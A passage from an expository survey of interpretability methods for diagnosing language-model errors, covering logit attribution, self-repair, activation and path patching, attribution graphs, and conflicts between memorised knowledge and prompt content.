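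But the curve doesn't prove that two pathways exist. The early lead may reflect a general preference for a common word, and the later fall may be a correction that layers routinely make. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write during ordinary text processing. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, on a scale where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, which suggests that it was responding to that output. In the first run, though, even if layer 4 reversed everything layer 3 added, that would explain only 0.6 of the 1.8 that layer 4 takes away.

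The second run looks more like a missing capability, since the right answer never leads, but a layer's total can hide a conflict. Layer 3's −0.2 could be the sum of +1.5 from a head and −1.7 from an MLP layer. The right answer may also be present in a form that the lens cannot decode. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the logit lens with Patchscopes on 8,864 reasoning steps. In 24.4% of cases only Patchscopes found the correct answer, while the logit lens alone almost never did. Patchscopes can overstate what a model has computed, so the logit lens's true miss rate may be lower, but a flat logit-lens curve is still weak evidence that the right answer is absent.

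In the first error, layer 4 contributes more against the right answer than layer 5, where the sign flips. With the other contributions held fixed, removing layer 4 would leave a difference of +0.9, and removing layer 5 would leave +0.3. The sign flips in layer 5 only because the right answer still had a small lead after layer 4.

A component with almost no direct contribution may still decide the answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. They can do this because four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer their attention away from "John". Direct logit attribution credits the name movers, because the earlier heads affect the answer mainly through them. A similar early signal may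 have caused layer 4 to write −1.8 in the first run.

### Choosing what to compare

The measure works best when each answer is a single token. "United States" and "United Kingdom" start with the same word, so their first tokens have a logit difference of zero whichever country the model favours. Researchers can put "United" in the prompt and compare the logits of "States" and "Kingdom". They can also score each answer by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens, but each log-probability depends on the logits of the entire vocabulary, so the score no longer splits neatly into contributions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) notes that a similar linear split is exact, apart from rounding, for single-token labels and only approximate when an analysis combines several tokens.

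A badly chosen rival can make the model look more successful than it is, because the model can rank the right answer above that rival and still output a third word. On 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Yet the right name's average probability was only 49%, so other words must have received much of the rest. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured the model's accuracy on this task at 79.7%. Different sentence templates may explain part of the gap between 79.7% and 99.3%.

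The same problem affects intermediate layers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examined models that labelled news stories by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word, so comparing A with B there may only show which of two unlikely answers is more probable.

The difference can also fall while support for the right answer grows. If the right answer's logit rises from 2 to 5 while its rival's rises from 1 to 6, the difference drops from +1 to −1. Researchers can see this by plotting both logits after subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary from each. Otherwise, a component that raises every word's logit equally would appear to support both answers.

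### Components that oppose a right answer

Wang and colleagues found two of the suppressing heads in GPT-2 small, in layers 10 and 11. These *negative name movers* lower the score of the name they attend to, here "Mary", even though the model answers correctly.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the first of these heads on ordinary web text and found that it has a general function. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except this mechanism, the reduced version preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's output. They suggest that such heads may form to curb overconfidence or naive copying. Removing this head's direct effect turned GPT-2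 small from overconfident to underconfident.

Copy suppression lowers the score of a repeated word whether that word is right or wrong, so it doesn't favor a particular rival answer. It could still contribute to an error. In the iPhone prompt, a copy suppression head would lower the score of "Google", which the model has to copy, but not of "Apple", because that word doesn't appear in the prompt.

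Some apparent conflicts have nothing to do with either answer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-layer model in which six heads in a later layer together erased about 91% of what one early head had written. This erasure may free space in the residual stream. Direct logit attribution counts the early head's output as a push towards some word and the erasure as a push against it, even when the two mostly cancel.

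In one example, the prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", and the early head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". When Janiak and colleagues fed that head unrelated text, its apparent support for "bottom" stayed the same, so that support cannot have depended on the prompt. Other heads with high scores lost much of their apparent effect when given unrelated text. Janiak and colleagues therefore recommend testing prompts with different right answers and adding activation patching, which also captures indirect effects.

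### Components that make up for a missing one

Researchers can check an attribution by removing the component and seeing whether the logit difference changes by the expected amount. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little until then, began copying the name. Wang and colleagues suspected that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

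McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, which was trained without dropout. They removed one attention layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the top answer's logit. Part of this came from other attention layers, which raised the logit more than they had before. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit but lowered it less once it had already dropped.

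*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures this *self-repair* as the difference between the expected and actual drop in a logit when a head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads across several model families on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit rose after the removal.

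Some of this repair requires no other component to take over. Removing a head usually shrinks the final vector, and the normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. If σ and σ′ are the sizes before and after, and the head contributed c to a logit z, the new logit is

z′ = (σ/σ′)(z − c).

With z = 15, c = 0.5 and σ/σ′ = 1.02, the logit falls to 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Logit differences are less sensitive to this because they are usually smaller than the logits. Removing the same contribution from a logit difference of 2 would lower it by 0.47, close to the expected 0.5.

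Copy suppression also causes repair, because a suppressing head has less to suppress once the copying heads are removed. According to McDougall and colleagues, the two negative heads account for 39% of the repair after the name movers are removed.

Self-repair can hide a mechanism that promotes the wrong answer. In the first run of the example, removing layer 4 should raise the difference from −0.9 to +0.9 and correct the answer. If later layers restored 70% of what layer 4 had contributed, the difference would reach only −0.36 and the model would still be wrong. A researcher might then conclude that layer 4 hardly mattered, although it contributed more to the error than any other layer. Recomputing every component's direct contribution after the removal would reveal the compensation. Removing the compensating components as well would show whether the wrong answer depends on the whole group.

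## Comparing inputs that succeed with inputs that fail

Splitting a failing run into contributions shows which components favoured each answer, but not why the model fails on this input when it succeeds on similar ones. To investigate that, researchers compare the failing input with a closely matched one that the model gets right. The two inputs are called a *contrast pair*, a term also used for two inputs that call for different answers.

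### What to change and what to keep

A comparison can find only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Pairing this prompt with "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Pairing it with an Italian version changes the language instead, so the comparison would find components that track the language and could miss those that recall where landmarks are.

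A useful comparison for the iPhone error would be a prompt that makes the same claim about an invented product, such as "Redefine: Velora was developed by Google. Velora was developed by". The instruction, word order and right answer stay the same, but the model has no memory of the product that would favour "Apple".

The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, because researchers usually copy activations between matching positions. If "iPhone" takes one token and "Velora" takes three, every later word has a different position in the two runs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, handles unequal lengths by copying only up to the length of the shorter input, but this doesn't line up the words.

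The prompts should also share a format. If only the successful prompt ends with "Answer:", a repair may come from that cue rather than from memory. Word frequency is harder to control here because an invented name, unlike "iPhone", is unfamiliar and also has no stored maker. A third prompt about a well-known Samsung product would help, since the product is familiar but gives the model no reason to favour "Apple".

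### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching tests which of the differences between two runs matter:

1. Run the model on one prompt, the source, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the other prompt, the destination, and record the logit difference.
3. Run the destination prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position. Let the rest of the computation continue normally.
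4. Record the new logit difference, then repeat the procedure for other components.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the whole residual stream at a given layer and position, then moving to single heads or MLP layers once the relevant region is clear.

When the source is the successful run, researchers often report how much of the gap between the runs a patch closes:

R = (d_patched − d_fail) / (d_success − d_fail).

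A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the successful run's logit difference. In the toy iPhone model, d_fail is −1.2. Suppose that for "Velora" the prompt pathway still adds 3.0 to "Google", but the memory pathway adds only 1.0 to "Apple" instead of 4.2. Then d_success is +2.0 and the gap is 3.2.

| Patch from the successful run into the failing run | New logit difference | Recovery score |
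|---|---|---|
| Prompt pathway | −1.2 | 0 |
| Part of the memory pathway, lowering its push from 4.2 to 2.6 | +0.4 | 0.50 |
| Whole memory pathway | +2.0 | 1 |
| A patch that disrupts the model and removes both pushes | 0 | 0.38 |

The prompt pathway scores 0 because it does the same thing in both runs, even though the right answer depends on it. Patching a success into a failure can therefore identify the rival but miss the pathway for the right answer. To find that pathway, researchers would have to ablate it or use a pair of prompts that name different makers.

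The last row shows a false positive that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about, in which damage alone looks like partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately can expose it. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Copying an activation from the successful run into the failing run (*denoising*) tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the right answer. The reverse (*noising*) tests whether the successful run's own activation was necessary. Both directions give the same result in the toy model because the contributions are added together, but the results can differ when components depend on each other.

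If two rival mechanisms can each cause the error alone, denoising them one at a time doesn't repair the failing run, because the other still causes the error, but copying either into the successful run makes it fail. If either of two heads can supply the right answer, restoring one repairs the failing run, but disrupting one in the successful run has little effect because the other takes over. The backup heads in GPT-2 small behave roughly in this second way.

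Showing that a component is sufficient also gives little evidence of where the difference arose. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model in which one head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later unit turns the combination into a prediction of "Prize". Copying the later unit's saved activation into a run on random words is enough to restore "Prize", because that activation already includes the head's effect. Copying the final vector at the last position always gives a score of 1, so that score doesn't help locate where the difference arose.

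*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler substitute for the mechanism preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control. A later section discusses the objection that patching can itself create the mechanisms it seems to reveal.

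### Isolating one connection

An ordinary patch affects everything that comes after it. *Path patching* limits the effect to one connection, such as the one between an early head (the sender) and a later head (the receiver). In their version for GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues first save the activations from both prompts. They then rerun the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the other prompt and all other heads held at their original outputs, and record what the receiver would have computed. Finally, they run the original prompt again, set only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

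Holding the other heads fixed excludes effects that pass through them. The MLP layers are still recomputed, so the measured connection includes any effect that passes through an MLP layer.

Path patching can show whether a suspected rival component acts independently. A late component might lower "Google" only because an earlier head raised it, as in copy suppression, or it might retrieve "Apple" by itself. Changing the early head's output should affect the late component along the path between them only in the first case. Researchers can trace a whole mechanism this way by working backwards from the output. However, *The Same But Different* (2024), which applied path patching to models trained in different languages, points out that the method alone identifies which heads matter but not what they do.

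### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP layers usually do many unrelated jobs, so patching an entire head or layer can change several things at once. *Attribution graphs* instead describe the computation on one prompt in terms of features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first step is to build a *replacement model*, which keeps the original model's attention layers but replaces its MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network trained to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs from a small number of active features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. With this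 version, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

An agreement rate of 50% is too low for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement to each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and hold the normalisation and attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) fixed. The adjusted model reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another becomes linear. If a feature has activation a and its connection to a second feature has weight w, it contributes a × w to the second feature's input. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection weight of −0.4 contributes −0.8.

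The graph has a node for each prompt token, active feature, reconstruction error and likely output token, and its edges are these contributions. Pruning the weakest parts typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model answered "basketball" with 65% confidence, and the graph contained two main paths. One started at "plays" and "sport" and raised the scores of several sports, including basketball and football. The other started at the name and raised "basketball" while lowering "football", so only this path distinguished the two.

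A graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group, which is good evidence that the two paths are separable. The tests are coarse, however, because they usually change whole groups of features, often reversing their activations instead of just removing them, and choose the range of layers with the largest effect. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation, but predictions became much worse many layers after the change.

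Much of the computation also goes unexplained. In one graph presented as representative, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced through features back to the prompt, and the rest came from reconstruction errors. When Claude received a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal.

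The method also fixes the attention patterns, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to one word over another, a gap that matters especially for studying competition. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show that the model found it by matching the second "Aunt" with the first. If a model fails because a head attended to the wrong name, the graph will also miss the cause.

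The graph also shows only active features. If a competing mechanism has completely suppressed a feature that would have led to the right answer, that feature won't appear in the graph of the failing run. Ameisen and colleagues dealt with this by pairing prompts that contained familiar names with prompts that contained unfamiliar ones, and examining features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair.

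### Comparing thousands of correct and incorrect steps

A contrast pair can explain one error, but it takes many runs to learn whether other errors look similar inside the model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution graphs for individual steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model evaluated Boolean (true/false) and arithmetic expressions, and solved school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

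For the two kinds of expression, the researchers kept a step only if a larger Llama model and a computer program agreed on whether the step was correct. For the word problems, they relied on the larger model alone. They discarded every step after the first wrong one, because a later step can apply correct arithmetic to a wrong number.

They reduced each graph to a list of statistics, such as the number of active features, the strength of their activations and the density of connections. They then trained a standard classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong. The scores below give the chance that a classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50%.

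| Task | Steps | Wrong steps | Graph classifier | Best alternative method | Graph classifier trained on one other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 45.8% or 61.6% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 55.1% or 69.6% |
| Word problems | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 44.4% or 57.0% |

The alternatives included the model's own confidence and simple probes of its activations. Even the arithmetic score would produce many false alarms. When the classifier catches 95% of the errors, it also flags 37% of the correct steps. Among 1,000 steps with 12 errors, it would catch about 11 errors and wrongly flag about 366 correct steps.

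The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks, which suggests that wrong steps have no common signature, at least in these statistics. A classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well as the specialised one on arithmetic and slightly better on word problems, so one classifier can learn several signatures. The poor transfer is some evidence against a single internal pattern behind all errors, but not against competition in general, since different pathways could compete in different tasks.

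Zhao and colleagues computed each graph at the end of the step, when the model had already written the wrong result. The signature could therefore reflect the presence of a mistake in the text instead of its cause. When they used graphs from just before the step began, the arithmetic score fell only to 86%, so much of the signal comes before the error. That signal might still indicate that a step is hard. The classifier outperformed other methods at each difficulty level they tested, measured by the number of operators, but steps within a level can also differ in difficulty.

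Interventions give more direct evidence about causes. On the expression (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding them. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers used the graph to find a highly active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

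The right operation seems to have lost a competition here. No later layer remained to work out that addition should come first, so support for the right operation must already have been present. In a second example, the model misread a leading minus sign and answered −42 instead of −41. Strengthening a multiplication feature corrected the answer, which suggests that a pathway was too weak. Zhao and colleagues describe both examples as exploratory case studies. The examples don't show how often such repairs work or how many correct steps the same changes would make wrong.

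In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for questions that a model answers using retrieved documents. They collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B for each of three datasets. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and their influence was less concentrated in a few nodes. When the documents included distracting passages, the question's words also influenced each other less in the graphs of wrong answers, and had more influence on answer words that matched the documents.

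Guo and colleagues then increased attention within the question in the early layers, halved attention to the documents there, and strengthened the question's influence in later layers. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 answers. This supports the idea that some errors came from relying too heavily on the documents. But they made all three changes together, so we can't tell whether weakening the documents' influence or strengthening the question's raised accuracy. The correct and incorrect answers were also equal in number but weren't contrast pairs, so harder questions could have caused both the errors and the differences between the graphs.

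### Starting from ordinary failures

Errors in ordinary use don't come with a matched successful prompt. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead kept the prompt the same and compared two possible next tokens. They collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on benchmarks of instruction following, tool use, mathematics and programming. For each failure, they looked for the first token where the model went wrong and an alternative that would correct the error. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1.

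About a fifth of the failures met these conditions, with rates from 17% for tool use to 41% for mathematics. This share doesn't measure how common competition is, because the conditions exclude close contests and errors that build up over many tokens, and a model that recovers after receiving the right token may not have been able to find that token on its own. Still, explanations based on two rival tokens currently apply to a minority of benchmark failures.

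For the cases that qualified, Tan and colleagues distributed the logit difference backwards through the layers to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed to it. The most common pattern was too little weight on relevant words. One model told not to use commas wrote one anyway, and the word "commas" in the instruction had not made it less likely to do so. Such cases look more like a weak pathway for the correct output than a strong competing one. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained.

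One failure did look like a close contest between two tokens. After repeating a request as instructed, the model should have continued with an opening pair of angle brackets, but it wrote "First". The estimated support for the two tokens grew at a similar rate until the brackets moved ahead at layer 16. "First" then gained more in the later layers and ended with a logit 5.25 higher. As in the earlier example, the right answer led and was then overtaken, but the evidence here comes only from attribution, not from intervening on the layers involved.

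*HPFA* (2026) pairs successful and failed reasoning traces to find the step that caused a failure. It uses only the written steps, so researchers can use it to decide where to look but not to learn what happened inside the model. Its graph of how steps depend on each other raised results by 18.6 percentage points on one programming benchmark but lowered them by 4.5 points on GSM8K.

### Putting activations into words

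Attribution graphs take expert effort to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces *natural language autoencoders*, which produce text instead. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and the trained systems captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

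The researchers used these descriptions to study an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was really a native Russian speaker. The word "vodka" in the prompt might have explained this, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies.

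Changing one word and checking whether the failure persists is a simple use of a contrast pair. This check was needed because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, the descriptions sometimes include false details about the prompt, although their general theme is usually right. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

Researchers can also use the descriptions to intervene on the model. When Claude was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. At a sufficient strength, this changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Some of the other completions were incoherent, possibly because the plan was spread over several tokens or mattered more at a different layer.

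## Memorised knowledge against what the prompt says

A language model can answer a question from what it stored during training or from what the prompt contains. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when these two sources support different answers. *Memory vs. Context?* also describes conflicts between two documents, and conflicts within a model's memory, which show up when rewording a question changes the model's answer.

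Relying on either memory or the prompt can lead to an error. A model that ignores an up-to-date document may name a chief executive who was replaced after its training ended, while a model that relies on a false document repeats the falsehood. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) gives an example in which one user needs both sources. A summary of a newspaper opinion piece should stick to the article, but a list of criticisms should draw on what the model already knows. Using memory or the prompt therefore counts as an error only if the task determines which source the model should use.

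### How often the prompt wins

In an early study, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues gave models documents in which they had replaced the answer with another name. One document said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the question was whom the country fought in the First World War. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original document. T5, a Google model, still gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases when trained on one set of questions and up to 75% when trained on another.

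If p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substituted ones, their *memorisation ratio* is

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

On questions similar to the training data, this ratio rose from under 15% in a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, which were common. When Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of them, the model had invented the answer in almost half. Competition between the memorised answer and the one in the prompt doesn't explain those cases.

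More recent models usually follow the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Some of the questions are so obscure that the models may never have memorised the answers. But on the top third of questions by Wikipedia page views, four of the five models tested still followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time, and the fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, followed it 72% of the time.

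The models followed the false sentence less often when it was presented as a new source after they had already answered the question. Claude followed it in 85.1% of these cases and GPT-5.5 in 84.0%, and all five models held on to well-known facts more often than obscure ones. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they still followed the false sentence in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Jeripity Venkata also cites a result in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it should have answered from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible falsehood.

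Accepting a false statement thus seems to have become a more common error than ignoring a correct document. However, the tests differ in the clues they contain. Swapping a name in a longer passage can leave details that still fit the original answer, which gives the model a reason to distrust the passage, while a single confident sentence has no such details.

### Scaling one attention head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for the components behind such conflicts in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the country's capital. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals. Models gave the memorised capital more often when the country was common in the training text. They were less likely to repeat the city in the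 prompt when it was a common one, such as Beijing.

They then used direct logit attribution on Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 attention heads, to find heads that consistently favoured the memorised capital or the prompt's city. They multiplied the output of each promising head by different factors on a small set of examples and kept the head and factor that worked best. Multiplying the output of one "memory head" by −0.7 raised the share of answers with the prompt's city from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share with the memorised capital from 43% to 4%.

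This is a large effect for one head, but a negative factor reverses the head's output, so the head now opposes whatever it normally promotes. The result shows that the head can influence which city the model names, but not that its normal output was why the model failed to name the prompt's city. Only 43% of the original answers contained the memorised capital, so at least 17 of the 60 percentage points gained must have come from answers that had named neither city.

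Increasing the share of memorised answers was harder. Strengthening the same head raised it only to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) likewise found that inducing copying was easier than inducing recall. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention heads may not be enough, because the MLP layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

The memory head's role also seems narrow. The words its weights promote most strongly are largely geographical, and the intervention failed on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many fields. There it reduced both memorised answers and answers taken from the prompt, and produced more answers that matched neither. The head is probably part of a pathway for recalling places rather than one that favours memory in general.

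### Facts that win because copying loses

Ortu and colleagues used a wider range of facts in their "Redefine" prompts, including the iPhone example. In GPT-2 small, the early layers contributed almost nothing to the difference in score between the prompt's word and the memorised one. The prompt's word began to score higher after the fifth layer, and attention heads contributed more to this advantage than MLP layers did.

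The toy model of the iPhone prompt has a memory pathway that raises "Apple". In GPT-2 small, however, the two attention heads that most favoured the fact attended to "Google" and lowered its score, and did little to raise "Apple". They accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total push towards the fact. One is the copy suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied, and the other is the second negative name mover.

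Since "Google" is the right answer to the "Redefine" prompt, removing these heads should correct errors, and it did. The share of prompts on which the fact won fell from 4.13% to 0.65%, so about five in six errors disappeared. Ortu and colleagues also did the opposite, multiplying the two heads' attention to the prompt's answer by five, and the fact then won in 50% of cases. A similar change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised the fact's share from 30% to 50%.

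In GPT-2 small, "Apple" wins mainly because the model suppresses a copied word. The two sides are not fully independent, since the heads that do the suppressing would have less to suppress if copying were weaker.

Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the wording mattered as much as the intervention. The table gives the share of GPT-2 small's answers that stated the fact, counting only answers that matched the fact or the false statement.

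| Prompt | Unmodified model | Attention of the two heads multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine:", false statement, same sentence to complete | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Fact Check:", false statement, same sentence to complete | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Redefine:", false statement, then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

The model stated the fact slightly less often after "Fact Check:" than after "Redefine:", although a fact check calls for the truth. It seems to have been completing a repeated sentence, whatever the first word asked for. The same copying therefore produces right answers to one prompt and wrong answers to the other. Replacing the repeated sentence with a question removed much of copying's advantage without any change to the model. (The 94.0% also leaves out more than 1,300 answers that matched neither option. Including them would lower it to about 64%.)

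For many of the prompts, a model can also get the "fact" by copying the maker's name from the prompt, without remembering who made the product. More than half of the prompts concern vehicles or electronics, and most of the product names in these groups begin with the maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by subject, strengthening the two heads made the fact win most of the time only for vehicles, electronics and telecommunications. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads they could find raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

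### One direction that selects the source

The prompts in these studies do not clearly tell the model which source to use. Minder and colleagues added an explicit instruction, such as "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context", to otherwise identical prompts. They measured *pair accuracy*, which gives credit only if the model answers correctly under both instructions, so a model that always follows the same source scores zero. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored about 90%.

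They then looked for where the model settles whether to answer from memory or from the prompt. They copied the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last token from a run with one instruction into a run with the other, and this was enough to switch the source. Yet when they switched the model to the prompt's answer, that answer remained unlikely until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to carry the choice of source, not the answer.

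Next, they searched for a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that represents this choice. Let h be the vector at the last token and u a vector of length 1. The intervention removes the part of h that lies along u and puts a fixed amount c in its place:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

Minder and colleagues trained u so that copying only this part between runs with opposite instructions would switch the answer. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set c to 6 to get the prompt's answer or −6 to get the memorised one. The fine-tuned model's pair accuracy was 83% with this method, compared with 95% with written instructions. The same direction gave 73% in the version without fine-tuning, well above that version's accuracy with written instructions. They found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

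These results could reflect either competition or a switch. In a competition, the model computes both answers and outputs the stronger one. With a switch, an earlier signal determines which answer the later layers retrieve, and the other answer may never form. The memorised answer and the prompt's answer enter at partly different layers, which suggests separate mechanisms. But both depend on layer 24, and Minder and colleagues propose that this layer loads one answer or the other according to the signal.

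The two accounts also predict different results if researchers set the signal to "memory" and then ablate the components that retrieve the memorised answer. The model should give the prompt's answer if that answer had been competing all along, but its output should match neither source if it never retrieved the prompt's answer. A mixture is also possible, as in the Stroop network of Cohen and colleagues, where the instruction favoured one pathway without shutting off the other.

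If a switch selects between memorised knowledge and the prompt, some errors would need a different diagnosis. Across versions of Llama, pair accuracy had a correlation of 0.908 with how far apart the two instructions placed the model along the direction u. Versions with low accuracy tended to show little separation. Such a model may have working mechanisms for both answers but fail to select between them, in which case neither answer has strictly lost a competition.

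A model may also answer from memory because it processes the competing information too late, as with the renamed capital in the study by Lepori and colleagues. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) studied conflicts in Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models when an image, instead of text, identified the subject of the question. Back-patching reduced the number of memorised answers, and in Ministral it brought the share of answers that followed the prompt closer to the level seen with text. The paper links the difference between images and text to representations that do not align early enough.

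### Believable conclusions and valid ones

Memory can also interfere with logic. "All pilots are people" and "All people are blond" together imply that all pilots are blond, although this is false. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found a significant belief bias in most of the models it tested.

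*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) traces how GPT-2 Medium completes such arguments. It starts with arguments about letters, whose conclusions are neither believable nor unbelievable: "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Some heads copy the first premise and favour B. Others detect that B appears in both premises, and a head in layer 11 then lowers B's score. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt. The model therefore reaches the valid answer, C, by overcoming a tendency to copy the first premise.

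When averages replaced the outputs of all the other heads, these heads could still reproduce the full model's preference for the right answer for letters and for true premises. For false premises, they were still necessary but no longer sufficient. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that heads holding world knowledge interfere with the reasoning.

The result doesn't fit that explanation well. If the other heads had been working against the right answer, removing them should have increased its lead. Instead, the lead was smaller than in the whole model, which suggests some of the removed heads had been helping. The experiment also compares "blond" with "people", and completing the sentence with "people" repeats the first premise and makes a true statement, so a preference for "people" could come from copying, belief or both.

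The effect of false premises on accuracy also varies between models. When the premises were false rather than true, accuracy fell from 81% to 70% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 99% to 90% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but rose from 31% to 43% in Pythia 1B. There is good evidence of belief bias in the behaviour of many models, but this study does not establish that a competing belief pathway exists.

### A user's opinion against the model's knowledge

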